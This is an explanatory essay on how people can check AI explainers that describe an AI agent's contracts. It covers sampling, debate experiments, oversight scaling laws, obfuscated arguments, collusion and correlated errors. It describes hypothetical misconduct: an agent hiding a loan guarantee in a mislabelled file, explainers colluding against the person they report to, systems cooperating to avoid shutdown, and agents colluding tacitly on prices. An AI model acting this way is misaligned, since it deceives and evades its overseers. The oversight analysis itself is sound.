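The principal might let a cheaper AI system question the explainer on their behalf. *Trust but Verify* (2026) studies a version of this in which one language model challenges another's answer and then accepts or rejects it. The paper warns that neither completeness nor soundness is guaranteed. A model near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments and overlook flawed ones.

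*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports how often one model accepted another's right and wrong answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 101 of the 151 right initial answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 (67 per cent) and 7 of the 47 wrong ones (15 per cent). On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, it accepted 24 of 96 right answers (25 per cent) and 134 of 417 wrong ones (32 per cent), so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the same exam when it checked GPT-5.5, accepting 74 per cent of right answers, but it also accepted 37 per cent of wrong ones.

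Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 science questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these answers (6 per cent). When Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18 (9 per cent), though the difference could be chance. These rates cover only two styles of deception, whereas soundness must hold against all of them. Before relying on a verifier for contracts, a principal would at least want to know how it performs on contracts of similar difficulty when the other system is trying to deceive it.

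### A human reader who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues mainly study a human verifier. They add human error to the mathematics because people get tired and misread things, whereas the classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly.

In their example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before talking to the system, the organiser writes down every requirement the schedule must meet. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or room. The organiser then repeats the same procedure.

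1. Pick a requirement at random from the complete list.
2. Ask the AI system for the relevant entries.
3. Compare those entries with the original records.
4. Reject the claim if the check fails. Otherwise, add to the evidence in its favour, and accept the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance.

If an AI system schedules one speaker for a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser can reject the schedule just by comparing the two times, whatever explanation the system gives. The organiser doesn't need to know how the system made the schedule or whether the system is honest.

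Accepting a schedule takes much longer. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. If only one of 100 requirements fails, checking one at random misses the failure 99 times in 100, so *q* is 0.99. Let *c* be the lowest probability that the person carries out a check correctly. A false claim then passes the person's check with probability at most *q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If *c* is 0.9, *q̄* is 0.991 in this example.

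The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*, which is about 1.009 here. The person accepts the claim if the evidence reaches 1/δ, so a 5 per cent limit on false acceptance means a threshold of 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person will then ever accept a false claim with probability at most δ, however the AI system adapts its answers. This is because, if the claim is false, the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best. A gambler who starts such a game with one dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars.

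A second theorem covers true claims. If *a* is the lowest probability that an honest AI system supplies adequate records for a check, and *a* and *c* are the same for every check, the person accepts a true claim after *K* checks with a probability of at least (*ac*)ᴷ. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also gives them another chance to reject a true one by mistake. A review therefore has to be long enough to be sound but short enough to be complete, and sometimes no length is both.

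That happens with the conference schedule. Ten sessions produce 100 requirements, and an organiser who is right 90 per cent of the time needs 332 passed checks to reach the threshold. The number exceeds 100 because random draws repeat some requirements and the threshold has to allow for human error. Since the organiser can make a mistake on any of those checks, the guaranteed probability of accepting a perfect schedule falls below one in a trillion. If the organiser follows hunches four times out of five and draws at random the rest of the time, the number of checks rises to 1,663, because the theorem does not count those chosen by hunch. An organiser who could work without mistakes would do better to check all 100 requirements once.

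Zhang and colleagues assumed these error rates for illustration, and nobody has measured whether people can do such checks reliably. The value of *c* also has to hold when the AI system gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. An agent that drafts its own contracts would have many chances to do this.

### Why some claims are easy to check at random

Random checks work far better when an error shows up in many places. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that multiplies two large tables of numbers, or matrices, *A* and *B*, and claims that the product is *C*. A person with a calculating tool picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones and tests whether *A*(*Bt*) equals *Ct*. If even one entry in *C* is wrong, the test exposes the error at least half the time, so a false claim has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests. Assuming certain rates of human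 error, a person who runs five tests accepts a false claim at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a true claim at least 91 per cent of the time.

A guarantee is much easier to miss. It appears in one contract and changes nothing in the other 399. Cash records partly share the useful property of matrices, because if one company records a payment and the other doesn't, the totals don't balance. But a guarantee moves no money until the lender calls on it, so the accounts can balance while the parent is liable for 15 million dollars.

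Chen and colleagues give a more general condition for when a verifier can check a computation that depends on many human judgements. One of their examples is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. They show that the verifier needs only a small sample of the judgements if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements change. Their method is designed as an alternative to debate between two AI systems and needs only one prover. But they also cite a proof that no method can rely on a small sample for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement, the verifier may have to check them all.

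"Most of the group's contracts are ordinary leases" is a robust claim because one mistaken judgement would hardly affect it, while "No contract exposes the parent company" is fragile because a single exception makes it false. Claims about what could ruin a principal are often fragile in this way.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy can make some tasks more robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps if readers disagree about what a clause means, but not if none of them has opened the contract.

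### Checking 60 contracts out of 400

Suppose the explainer in version B claims that no contract exposes the parent company to another company's debts. The principal picks contracts at random, without repeats, and has a lawyer read each one in full, which takes half an hour.

If *b* of the 400 contracts are bad and the lawyer reads *n* of them, the chance of missing every bad one is

(400 − *n*)/400 × (399 − *n*)/399 × … , with *b* factors in all.

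| Bad contracts among the 400 | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 380 |
| 5 | 56% | 180 |
| 40 | 99.9% | 28 |

If the agent gives guarantees as a habit and has signed 40 of them, checking 60 of the 400 contracts will miss them all only about 0.1 per cent of the time. This costs 12,000 dollars in legal fees at 400 dollars an hour and is a very good test of the agent's general practice. But version B contains one bad contract, which 60 checks would miss 85 per cent of the time. To find it with 95 per cent probability, the lawyer would have to read 380 contracts for 76,000 dollars, which saves only 4,000 dollars, or ten hours of work, compared with reading all 400.

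These figures assume a lawyer who never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the lawyer handles each sound contract correctly 98 per cent of the time, and that one failed check is enough to reject the claim. A true claim would then survive 60 checks about 30 per cent of the time (0.98⁶⁰), and 380 checks about once in 2,000 reviews.

A principal who hears "rejected" for the 60 contracts then learns very little about whether there is a guarantee. The lawyer's mistakes make a true claim fail about 70 per cent of the time. If one contract is bad, and the lawyer recognises it 98 per cent of the time on reading it, the claim fails about 75 per cent of the time.

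In practice, a lawyer who thought they had found a guarantee would show it to a colleague before raising the alarm, which would remedy this problem. The first lawyer would wrongly flag an average of 1.2 in 60 sound contracts, so the second opinion would take well under an hour. If the second lawyer is also right 98 per cent of the time and makes independent mistakes, a true claim passes all 60 checks about 98 per cent of the time. Two lawyers may misread the same badly drafted clause in the same way. But even if they never do, a second opinion only corrects mistakes about contracts that somebody has read, so the chance of never reading the bad contract is still 85 per cent.

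A lawyer would be more likely to find the guarantee by reading the loan agreements first than by drawing contracts purely at random, because guarantees usually accompany loans. If 30 of the 400 contracts are loan agreements, reading them all would take 15 hours. This would probably work very well with a loyal agent that labels its contracts honestly, but a disloyal agent could put the guarantee in a document labelled as a maintenance contract. The principal could spend another 15 hours on 30 random contracts from the remaining 370, but the chance of finding the guarantee there would be only about 8 per cent. With some financial products, even reading everything may not be enough, because finding a deliberate flaw can be too hard for a computer.

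An explainer could still help by sorting the contracts and marking clauses for the lawyer to read, but the principal would have to check any report that there is nothing to find.

### Where the list of contracts comes from

All these calculations assume that the principal has a complete list of the contracts. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption about the schedule. The organiser writes the full list of requirements before the AI system says anything, so that its answers cannot change what the organiser checks. The organiser then compares the answers with fixed records.

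In version B, the agent signed the contracts and keeps the files. If it gives the principal a list of 399 contracts and leaves out the guarantee, the chance of drawing the guarantee is zero. Even if the lawyer reads all 399 without a mistake, the false claim will pass. An honest agent could also leave out the guarantee, since it may have accepted it through a lender's website and never saved a copy.

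The list therefore has to come from somewhere other than the agent. A company register can confirm which companies exist, and in some countries it also records which of their assets secure loans. A bank statement shows everyone who has paid the group or received money from it. In version B, it would show the 15 million dollars arriving from the lender, and the principal could then ask that lender for every agreement it has with any company in the group. This would reveal the guarantee without any sampling.

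Bank statements will not reveal a counterparty that has neither paid nor received anything. A guarantee given as a favour for another company's loan, for example, might not appear in the group's accounts. To find such commitments, the principal needs a record of them as the agent makes them. An outside firm could hold the companies' signing key and log every document it signs. The log would be complete only if the agent had no other way to bind the companies, and a broad instruction may already give it one.

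The list also has to stay fixed during the review. If the agent replaces a quarter of its contracts every year, it signs about two new ones a week. A lawyer working 40 hours a week would need nearly five weeks to read 380 contracts, and by then about nine of the 400 would have been replaced. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers one fixed claim, so a revised claim needs a new review. The principal could ask about the contracts as of a particular date and check each later contract before the agent signs it, which is easier if the agent signs few of them.

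In version A, the principal can read all 12 positions, so there is no sampling error. The list comes from the broker, and the principal can recheck any unclear line in a minute. But the broker's statement cannot rule out a thirteenth item held elsewhere, and an agent with broad powers could have signed a guarantee that appears on no statement. The principal can largely prevent both problems by limiting the agent's authority to one funded brokerage account.

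## Several explainers, collusion and shared error

Random sampling is a slow way to find a single hidden guarantee, because the lawyer doesn't know which of the 400 contracts to read. The principal might instead have a second explainer, which has also read them all, challenge the first one's account. Suppose the first claims that no contract exposes the parent company, and the second replies that clause 14 of a particular loan agreement does. The lawyer can check this by reading that clause, without trusting either system. Sampling enough contracts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the guarantee would have cost 76,000 dollars.

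One counterexample can disprove a claim that there is no guarantee, but the second explainer still has to notice the guarantee and report it.

### Debate and consultancy

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through contests of this kind, which they called debate. Two systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and the system the judge chooses earns the reward. Because each side can challenge any step in the other's argument, they can narrow a long dispute to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The two trace the function until they disagree only about which version of a library is running. The judge can look that up without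 understanding the rest of the program.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which one system argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the judge's position, as is a principal with one explainer. They add that in consultancies with human experts, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Experimenters normally make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the test is harsher than everyday use of a mostly honest explainer.

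### How accurate the judges are

In early experiments, human debaters had only one or two turns each and did not make judges significantly more accurate. Researchers then hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about a story that the judges could not see, as a speaker recounts in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Judges did significantly better with two debaters than with one consultant, and had a better sense of how likely they were to be right. But debate did not help when GPT-4 took the students' place, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

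Slightly newer models did better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and only the debaters could read the story. They could quote from it, much as an explainer might cite a contract and clause, and software marked each quotation that matched the text.

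| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | About 93% |

People who heard a debate about a story did almost as well as would be expected of people who had read it. This is the best experimental evidence that explainers can replace direct inspection, although the stories were only about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

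Khan and colleagues also made the systems more persuasive. This made the AI judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate in consultancies. Training a single explainer to be convincing may therefore make its mistakes harder to catch, while the same training could be harmless or even useful when the explainer has an opponent.

More recent evidence about people who talk to one model also suggests that truth has only a limited advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true and false positions were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their own view. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but participants gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence. In one experiment,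 arguing for the truth helped models less than it helped human persuaders. A principal who has never read the contracts will rarely be confident enough to resist a false explanation of them.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate more widely, on nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it did not always beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, although judges who read the article themselves did better still. When judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all.

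Version B contains both kinds of problem. The unread contracts are like the missing article, so a second explainer could help a lot by quoting the guarantee. Deciding whether the guarantee was worth accepting for a lower interest rate is more like the other tasks, because a principal may know every relevant fact and still be unable to weigh them.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend, as a real explainer would. Judges were equally convinced by right and wrong choices. When an opponent argued the other side, judges did slightly worse if the first system had chosen the right answer and much better if it had chosen the wrong one. This is a good reason to prefer two explainers to one, if they really oppose each other.

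In all these experiments, however, the judge already had the question and two possible answers. Nobody prompts the principal in version B to ask whether the parent has guaranteed a loan, so the second explainer would have to raise the question. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges were often close to guessing when they had to notice a missing fact.

### When the debaters are far more capable than the judge

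Agents and explainers may improve faster than the people or models that judge them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight would work as this gap grows. They rated models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games out of eleven. They had models play four games that pit an overseer against an opponent, fitted lines to the results, and used them to estimate the overseer's success against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability.

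| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find one secret opponent in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time. At this gap, hearing the debate makes the judge less than two percentage points more accurate than chance. In the other three games, a player who acted at random would almost never win.

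The estimates already assume that overseers work in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on up to the strongest. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the stages' chances. If each of three stages succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all three succeed only 73 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of stages that gave the best result for each game.

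Some details are more encouraging. On a set of tricky factual questions, more capable judges chose the right side more often, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. A principal would therefore gain by learning about guarantees or hiring a better judge. In the hidden-flaw game, which is the closest to version B, stronger models won more often, but mainly because more of their altered programs worked as planned. Once a flaw worked, the overseer was no more likely to miss it when a stronger model had written it. These were simplified games between models from early 2025 or earlier that were acting on instructions, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a real explainer would fail.

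### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater may also know that its opponent is wrong but be unable to show where, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes described in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with prime numbers.

A dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes. A quick mathematical test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. It picks a range, the dishonest debater divides that range again, and they continue until they reach a claim that the judge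 can check. That claim is probably true, so the honest debater probably loses.

The guarantee in version B isn't this kind of flaw, because an AI system can read 400 contracts and cite the clause. Such a flaw is more likely in claims about the combined behavior of many contracts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a game in which the dishonest side has to point out the error. One system, the prover, defends the claim, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

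1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims that together support it.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover earns points only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and it earns more when the error is larger. Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover has to pick one to dispute and will probably pick a true one, so the estimator's figure for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by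 hiding the flaw from both itself and the estimator.

The main theorem covers honest and dishonest provers. Let *d* be the number of rounds, *q* the number of subclaims per round, and λ a measure of how sensitive the argument is to small doubts.

- Completeness: an honest prover that knows the answer to every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, expects to earn at least 1/λᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator.
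- Soundness: for every prover, some estimator can hold the prover's average earnings to Pr[the prover is right]/λᵈ⁺¹ + η, where η can be as small as one likes.

A prover that is always wrong therefore earns at most η. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows with 1/η² and 8^*q*. With three subclaims per round, 8^*q* is 512, but with ten it is over a billion, so each step of the argument can have only a few subclaims. The soundness result also holds only on average over many questions. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this.

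An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most λε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies support the drug has a λ of 4, and it holds even if many of the studies are flawed. A claim that all 400 contracts are harmless has a λ of 400. If each contract has a 0.25 per cent chance of being harmful, that claim could, in the worst case, be certain to be false.

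An honest prover loses if its argument is unstable. Suppose the agent in version B has bought a hedge to cover the guarantee, and the explainer argues that the parent is therefore safe. The argument depends on the hedge paying in full, paying before the lender's deadline, and using the same valuation of the building as the lender. If any of these conditions fails, the parent is in trouble. The estimator can win by giving each condition a modest chance of failure, even if all three would have held.

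That may frustrate the agent, but a careful principal would probably share the estimator's doubts. The theorem is most useful for holdings that would stay safe even if the explainer got a few facts wrong. Version A is one of these, because an error about one of its 12 positions changes the total by only that position's value.

### Whether explainers would collude

In the game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, one system's gain is exactly the other's loss, so neither can gain by going easy on the other. But if both systems also have goals outside the game, they might both gain by misleading the judge. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might do this, but leave the problem out of their study. In Christiano's story, too, the factory colludes with its auditors.

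Some evidence supports the worry about collusion. *Modelling the oversight of deceptive interpretability agents* reported a small experiment in 2024 in which AI systems assigned to explain another model could jointly deceive an overseer. Methods for detecting collusion are also immature. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that detectors mostly register that someone told an agent to collude, rather than that the agent decided to.

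In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler restates his earlier argument that good design can prevent collusion even among systems far more capable than people. He says collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, and deal with each other repeatedly while observing what the others do. It is also easier when they all know these conditions hold, and when the scheme can survive a few of them refusing to join. Designers can reverse each of these conditions, and Drexler thinks they will often want to for ordinary reasons. For example, varied systems produce better proposals and criticism, and a model that treats each question separately gives more consistent results.

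In version B, an agent whose only explainer is a copy of itself meets nearly every condition for collusion, especially if the two exchange files for five years. Twenty different explainers that each read the contracts once and report separately meet very few of these conditions. One of them could also expose the scheme alone, because the principal needs only one accurate mention of the guarantee.

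Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that people will not be able to control superintelligent AI, disputes this. If twenty systems are much smarter than their overseers, and would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he considers it hubris to expect that people can make them defect. The systems can cooperate without liking each other or wanting the same things, as long as each prefers a share of the gains to being switched off. They might also be able to predict one another when people could not predict any of them, which would let them cooperate without discussing it.

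Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach would take something like a theorem. He disputes the claim that capable systems always collude, so he needs only some arrangements in which they don't, and an example of systems that would collude doesn't refute him. Yudkowsky expected no formal proof, since some possible set of systems would certainly fail to cooperate. He was asking which systems developers can produce by current methods. He accepted that fairly weak systems might not cooperate, but doubted that they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. His concession about weak systems matters more here than in the original dispute, because a principal who only wants loan agreements read has a much more modest aim.

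An intermediate view is that Drexler is right about large, varied and carefully designed groups, while Yudkowsky is right about two very capable systems with few constraints on them, including two debaters. A larger group can help, but only if its members differ. Suppose each explainer has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the guarantee despite a general temptation to stay silent. One explainer stays silent 90 per cent of the time, but if twenty decide independently, they all stay silent only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). If the twenty are copies that reason in the same way, they all make the same decision, and the figure remains 90 per cent.

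Keeping the systems apart may not be enough either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments in which DeepSeek-R1 agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents tended towards tacit collusion, keeping prices high without any agreement, even when instructed not to collude. The paper acknowledges that real markets are messier than its simulation, but argues that they would probably make collusion easier, because firms repeatedly face the same competitors and similar demand. Explainers do not set prices, but if several report to the same principal every quarter, they could see one another's reports and learn that none of them mentions guarantees.

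Auctioneers have dealt with a similar problem. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, note that open auctions let bidders signal to one another and punish anyone who breaks an agreement to collude. With sealed bids, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price before the others notice. Explainers could similarly submit their lists of dangerous contracts before seeing anyone else's, and only then debate the differences.

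### What a side deal costs to prevent

Economists studied the same problem among people long before AI explainers existed. In Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), a principal employs an agent and a supervisor, who sometimes obtains evidence about the agent. The supervisor can hide this evidence but cannot invent it. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent may pay the supervisor to hide it.

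Suppose people run version B, and the manager receives a tenth of any interest saved. The guarantee saves 150,000 dollars a year, so it earns the manager 15,000 a year, or 75,000 over five years. An auditor who reports the guarantee before the manager signs it would stop this income, so the manager could offer the auditor up to 75,000 dollars to keep quiet. Bribes are hard to conceal, and later versions of Tirole's model allow for this. If a third of the money is lost in the transfer, at most 50,000 dollars reaches the auditor.

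Let *G* be the manager's gain from silence, *k* the share of it that can reach the auditor, and *w* the reward that the principal pays for a documented report. A side deal is possible when

*kG* > *w*.

Here *kG* is 50,000 dollars, so a reward slightly above that prevents the deal. If the auditor finds such a guarantee in one case out of five, the reward costs the principal about 10,000 dollars on average. By the earlier estimate, the guarantee costs the principal 30,000 dollars a year, or 150,000 over five years, so the reward is well worth paying when it applies.

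The principal could instead reduce what the manager gains. If the manager received only a twentieth of the interest saved, *G* would fall to 37,500 dollars and the necessary reward to 25,000. But the manager would then have less reason to look for savings. In Tirole's model, too, the threat of collusion leads the principal to give the agent weaker incentives. So even when nobody ever takes a bribe, the principal must pay rewards or accept worse performance to keep supervision honest. A simplicity rule also limits *G*, since an agent that may not sign guarantees gains nothing by hiding one it could have signed lawfully.

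Two AI systems may be able to collude without paying each other. If developers reward both the agent and the explainer when the principal is satisfied, both gain from silence about the guarantee, so the explainer doesn't need a bribe as the auditor did. A developer could change this by rewarding the explainer for each danger it documents and not for the principal's approval. Tirole's inequality is a weaker guide to AI systems than to people, because nobody can be sure that a trained system will keep pursuing whatever its developers rewarded.

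Rewarding reports can also produce false reports. In Tirole's model, the supervisor cannot invent evidence. An explainer is almost as limited if every report has to cite a clause that a lawyer can read. Without that requirement, the principal might get alarms that nobody can verify, like those of the sceptical auditors in Christiano's story.

Competition authorities already use rewards to break up cartels. The European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros for fixing prices, but MAN avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues, who describe this case, suggest a similar arrangement for AI systems, in which the first to report a scheme gets the largest reward. Penalties are harder to apply to AI systems because a developer can alter a penalised model slightly and release it under a new name. Investigators may also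 be unable to tell whether two systems coordinated on purpose or just arrived at the same behaviour.

### When honest explainers make the same mistake

Two explainers can agree on a false account without colluding. If they were trained on nearly the same text, both may overlook the same unusual clause. A principal cannot tell from two matching summaries whether the explainers colluded, made the same mistake, or are both correct.

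Suppose each of two explainers misses a guarantee with probability *p*. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 10 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between misses | Chance that both miss the guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

A principal who assumes the explainers err independently expects the second explainer to remove nine-tenths of the risk. At a correlation of 0.6, the second explainer misses the guarantee 64 per cent of the time when the first has missed it, so it removes only about a third of the risk.

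More explainers may not help. Suppose that one guarantee in 16 has wording that every available model misses, and that each model independently misses 4 per cent of the others. Each model then misses 10 per cent of all guarantees, and any two both miss 6.4 per cent, as in the table. A hundred explainers would still all miss 6.25 per cent, so the principal would face almost the same risk as with two, despite having a hundred matching reports.

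In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes overlap, and that they became more alike as models became more capable. They allowed for the models' accuracy, because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are unrelated. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, so a second explainer may approve the first one's summary partly because it would have written something similar.

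Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models that picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different providers and architectures, which limits what a principal gains by choosing an explainer from another provider.

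The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas the ρ in the formula depends on how often they are wrong about the same items. If the only question is whether a contract contains a guarantee, two explainers that are both wrong necessarily give the same answer. To estimate ρ, a principal would have to test both explainers on contracts that lawyers have already marked and count how often both miss the same guarantee.

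Tests of summaries suggest that whether a second explainer helps depends on the kind of mistake. In Luo and colleagues' study of investment memos, some agents wrongly reported figures as undisclosed and others never did, so a second explainer would have been very useful. Failing to notice an omission, as with the guarantee, seems to be a more widespread weakness, because all the AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested had it.

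Some cases fall between collusion and shared error. METR's analysis agents adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, partly because they had read an account written by a system with something to hide. They had not agreed on anything, and their common training was not the only cause. Two explainers that both start from the agent's own description of its contracts could both go wrong in this way, even if their developers had built them very differently.

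Sealed reports and rewards for documented dangers make collusion harder, but they do not prevent shared error, where two honest systems both cannot detect the problem. Training the explainers differently helps with both collusion and shared error, and so does asking them different questions. For example, one explainer could list every promise the parent has made, while another works backwards from each loan to find out who would have to repay it.

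A principal can get some idea of whether the explainers are colluding or share a blind spot by testing them on contracts from an unrelated group of companies, in which a lawyer has already found every guarantee. If both explainers miss the same guarantees, they probably share a blind spot. If they find nearly all of them but never report anything against this agent, they may be colluding. It is also possible that the agent has learned to write clauses the explainers misread, or that it has signed no other guarantees.

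A different kind of source would help more than a third explainer. In the example with the one guarantee in 16, a third explainer lowers the chance of missing the guarantee from 6.4 per cent to about 6.3. If the principal instead writes to the lender, and the reply omits the guarantee 10 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to the explainers' errors, the chance that both explainers and the reply miss it falls to 0.64 per cent.

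## What finance learned from explaining complex holdings

For decades, investors have relied on other people's explanations of holdings too complex to inspect. Credit rating agencies, for example, graded securities built from pooled mortgages, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen vouched for the accounts of the energy company Enron. In both cases, the explanations failed badly enough to prompt official investigations and new laws. These explanations came from people rather than AI, but their readers were in much the same position as the principal in version B.

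### Triple-A ratings for pooled mortgages

A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, pools many loans and divides the income from them into tranches, some of which get paid before others. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge, 2011) gives an example. A bank pools 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The senior tranche receives the first $80 million and the junior tranche receives the rest, so the senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default.

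If each borrower has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting, independently of the others, the senior tranche loses money in about one case in 1,200. At 15 per cent, it loses money in about one case in 15. The average risk could also be 10 per cent if it were 7 per cent in nine years out of ten and 37 per cent in the tenth, when house prices fall everywhere. The senior tranche would then lose money about once in ten years. An investor who sees only the rating "AAA" cannot tell which of these assumptions the agency made.

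The two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, made such assumptions on a very large scale. Moody's rated 4.7 trillion dollars of mortgage securities and 736 billion dollars of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry. In 2006 it gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities, or about 36 per working day. The inquiry's chairman called it a "Triple-A factory", as reported in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody’s Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010). Many CDOs contained tranches of other securities. According to the Commission's final report, CDOs created new demand for lower-rated tranches, which had been hard to sell. Buyers of these CDOs relied on the rating of a structure made up of other rated structures.

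The ratings collapsed when borrowers began to default in large numbers. A Senate subcommittee found in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that the two agencies cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these products to junk from July 2007 onward. On one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. According to the report, these mass downgrades set off sales of assets that had lost their investment-grade status and damaged financial firms around the world.

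The agencies' customers were the companies whose products they rated. The agencies also failed to heed internal warnings about the mortgage market, according to Insurance Journal (2011). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, so that the law would no longer push investors to rely on ratings. But it did little to change who pays the agencies. The subcommittee suggested that the US Securities and Exchange Commission rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. A principal choosing an explainer would want a similar ranking of explainers, preferably one that counts missed guarantees.

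### Enron's entities and its auditor

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had formed 3,500 entities, 441 of them in the Cayman Islands, according to a 2,700-page congressional report summarised by the Levin Center. Those entities form more than six million possible pairs, compared with 1,770 for Version B's sixty companies.

Enron used some of these entities to keep investing in new businesses while maintaining strong credit ratings, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported. Enron could leave an entity's debts out of its own accounts if outsiders controlled the entity, at least on paper. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who devised this strategy, had a personal stake in some of the entities that Enron's staff negotiated with. Several entities also promised to compensate Enron if its investments lost value, but they would have paid largely with Enron's own shares. A summary could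 truthfully have described the investments as hedged, even though the hedges would fail if Enron's share price fell too.

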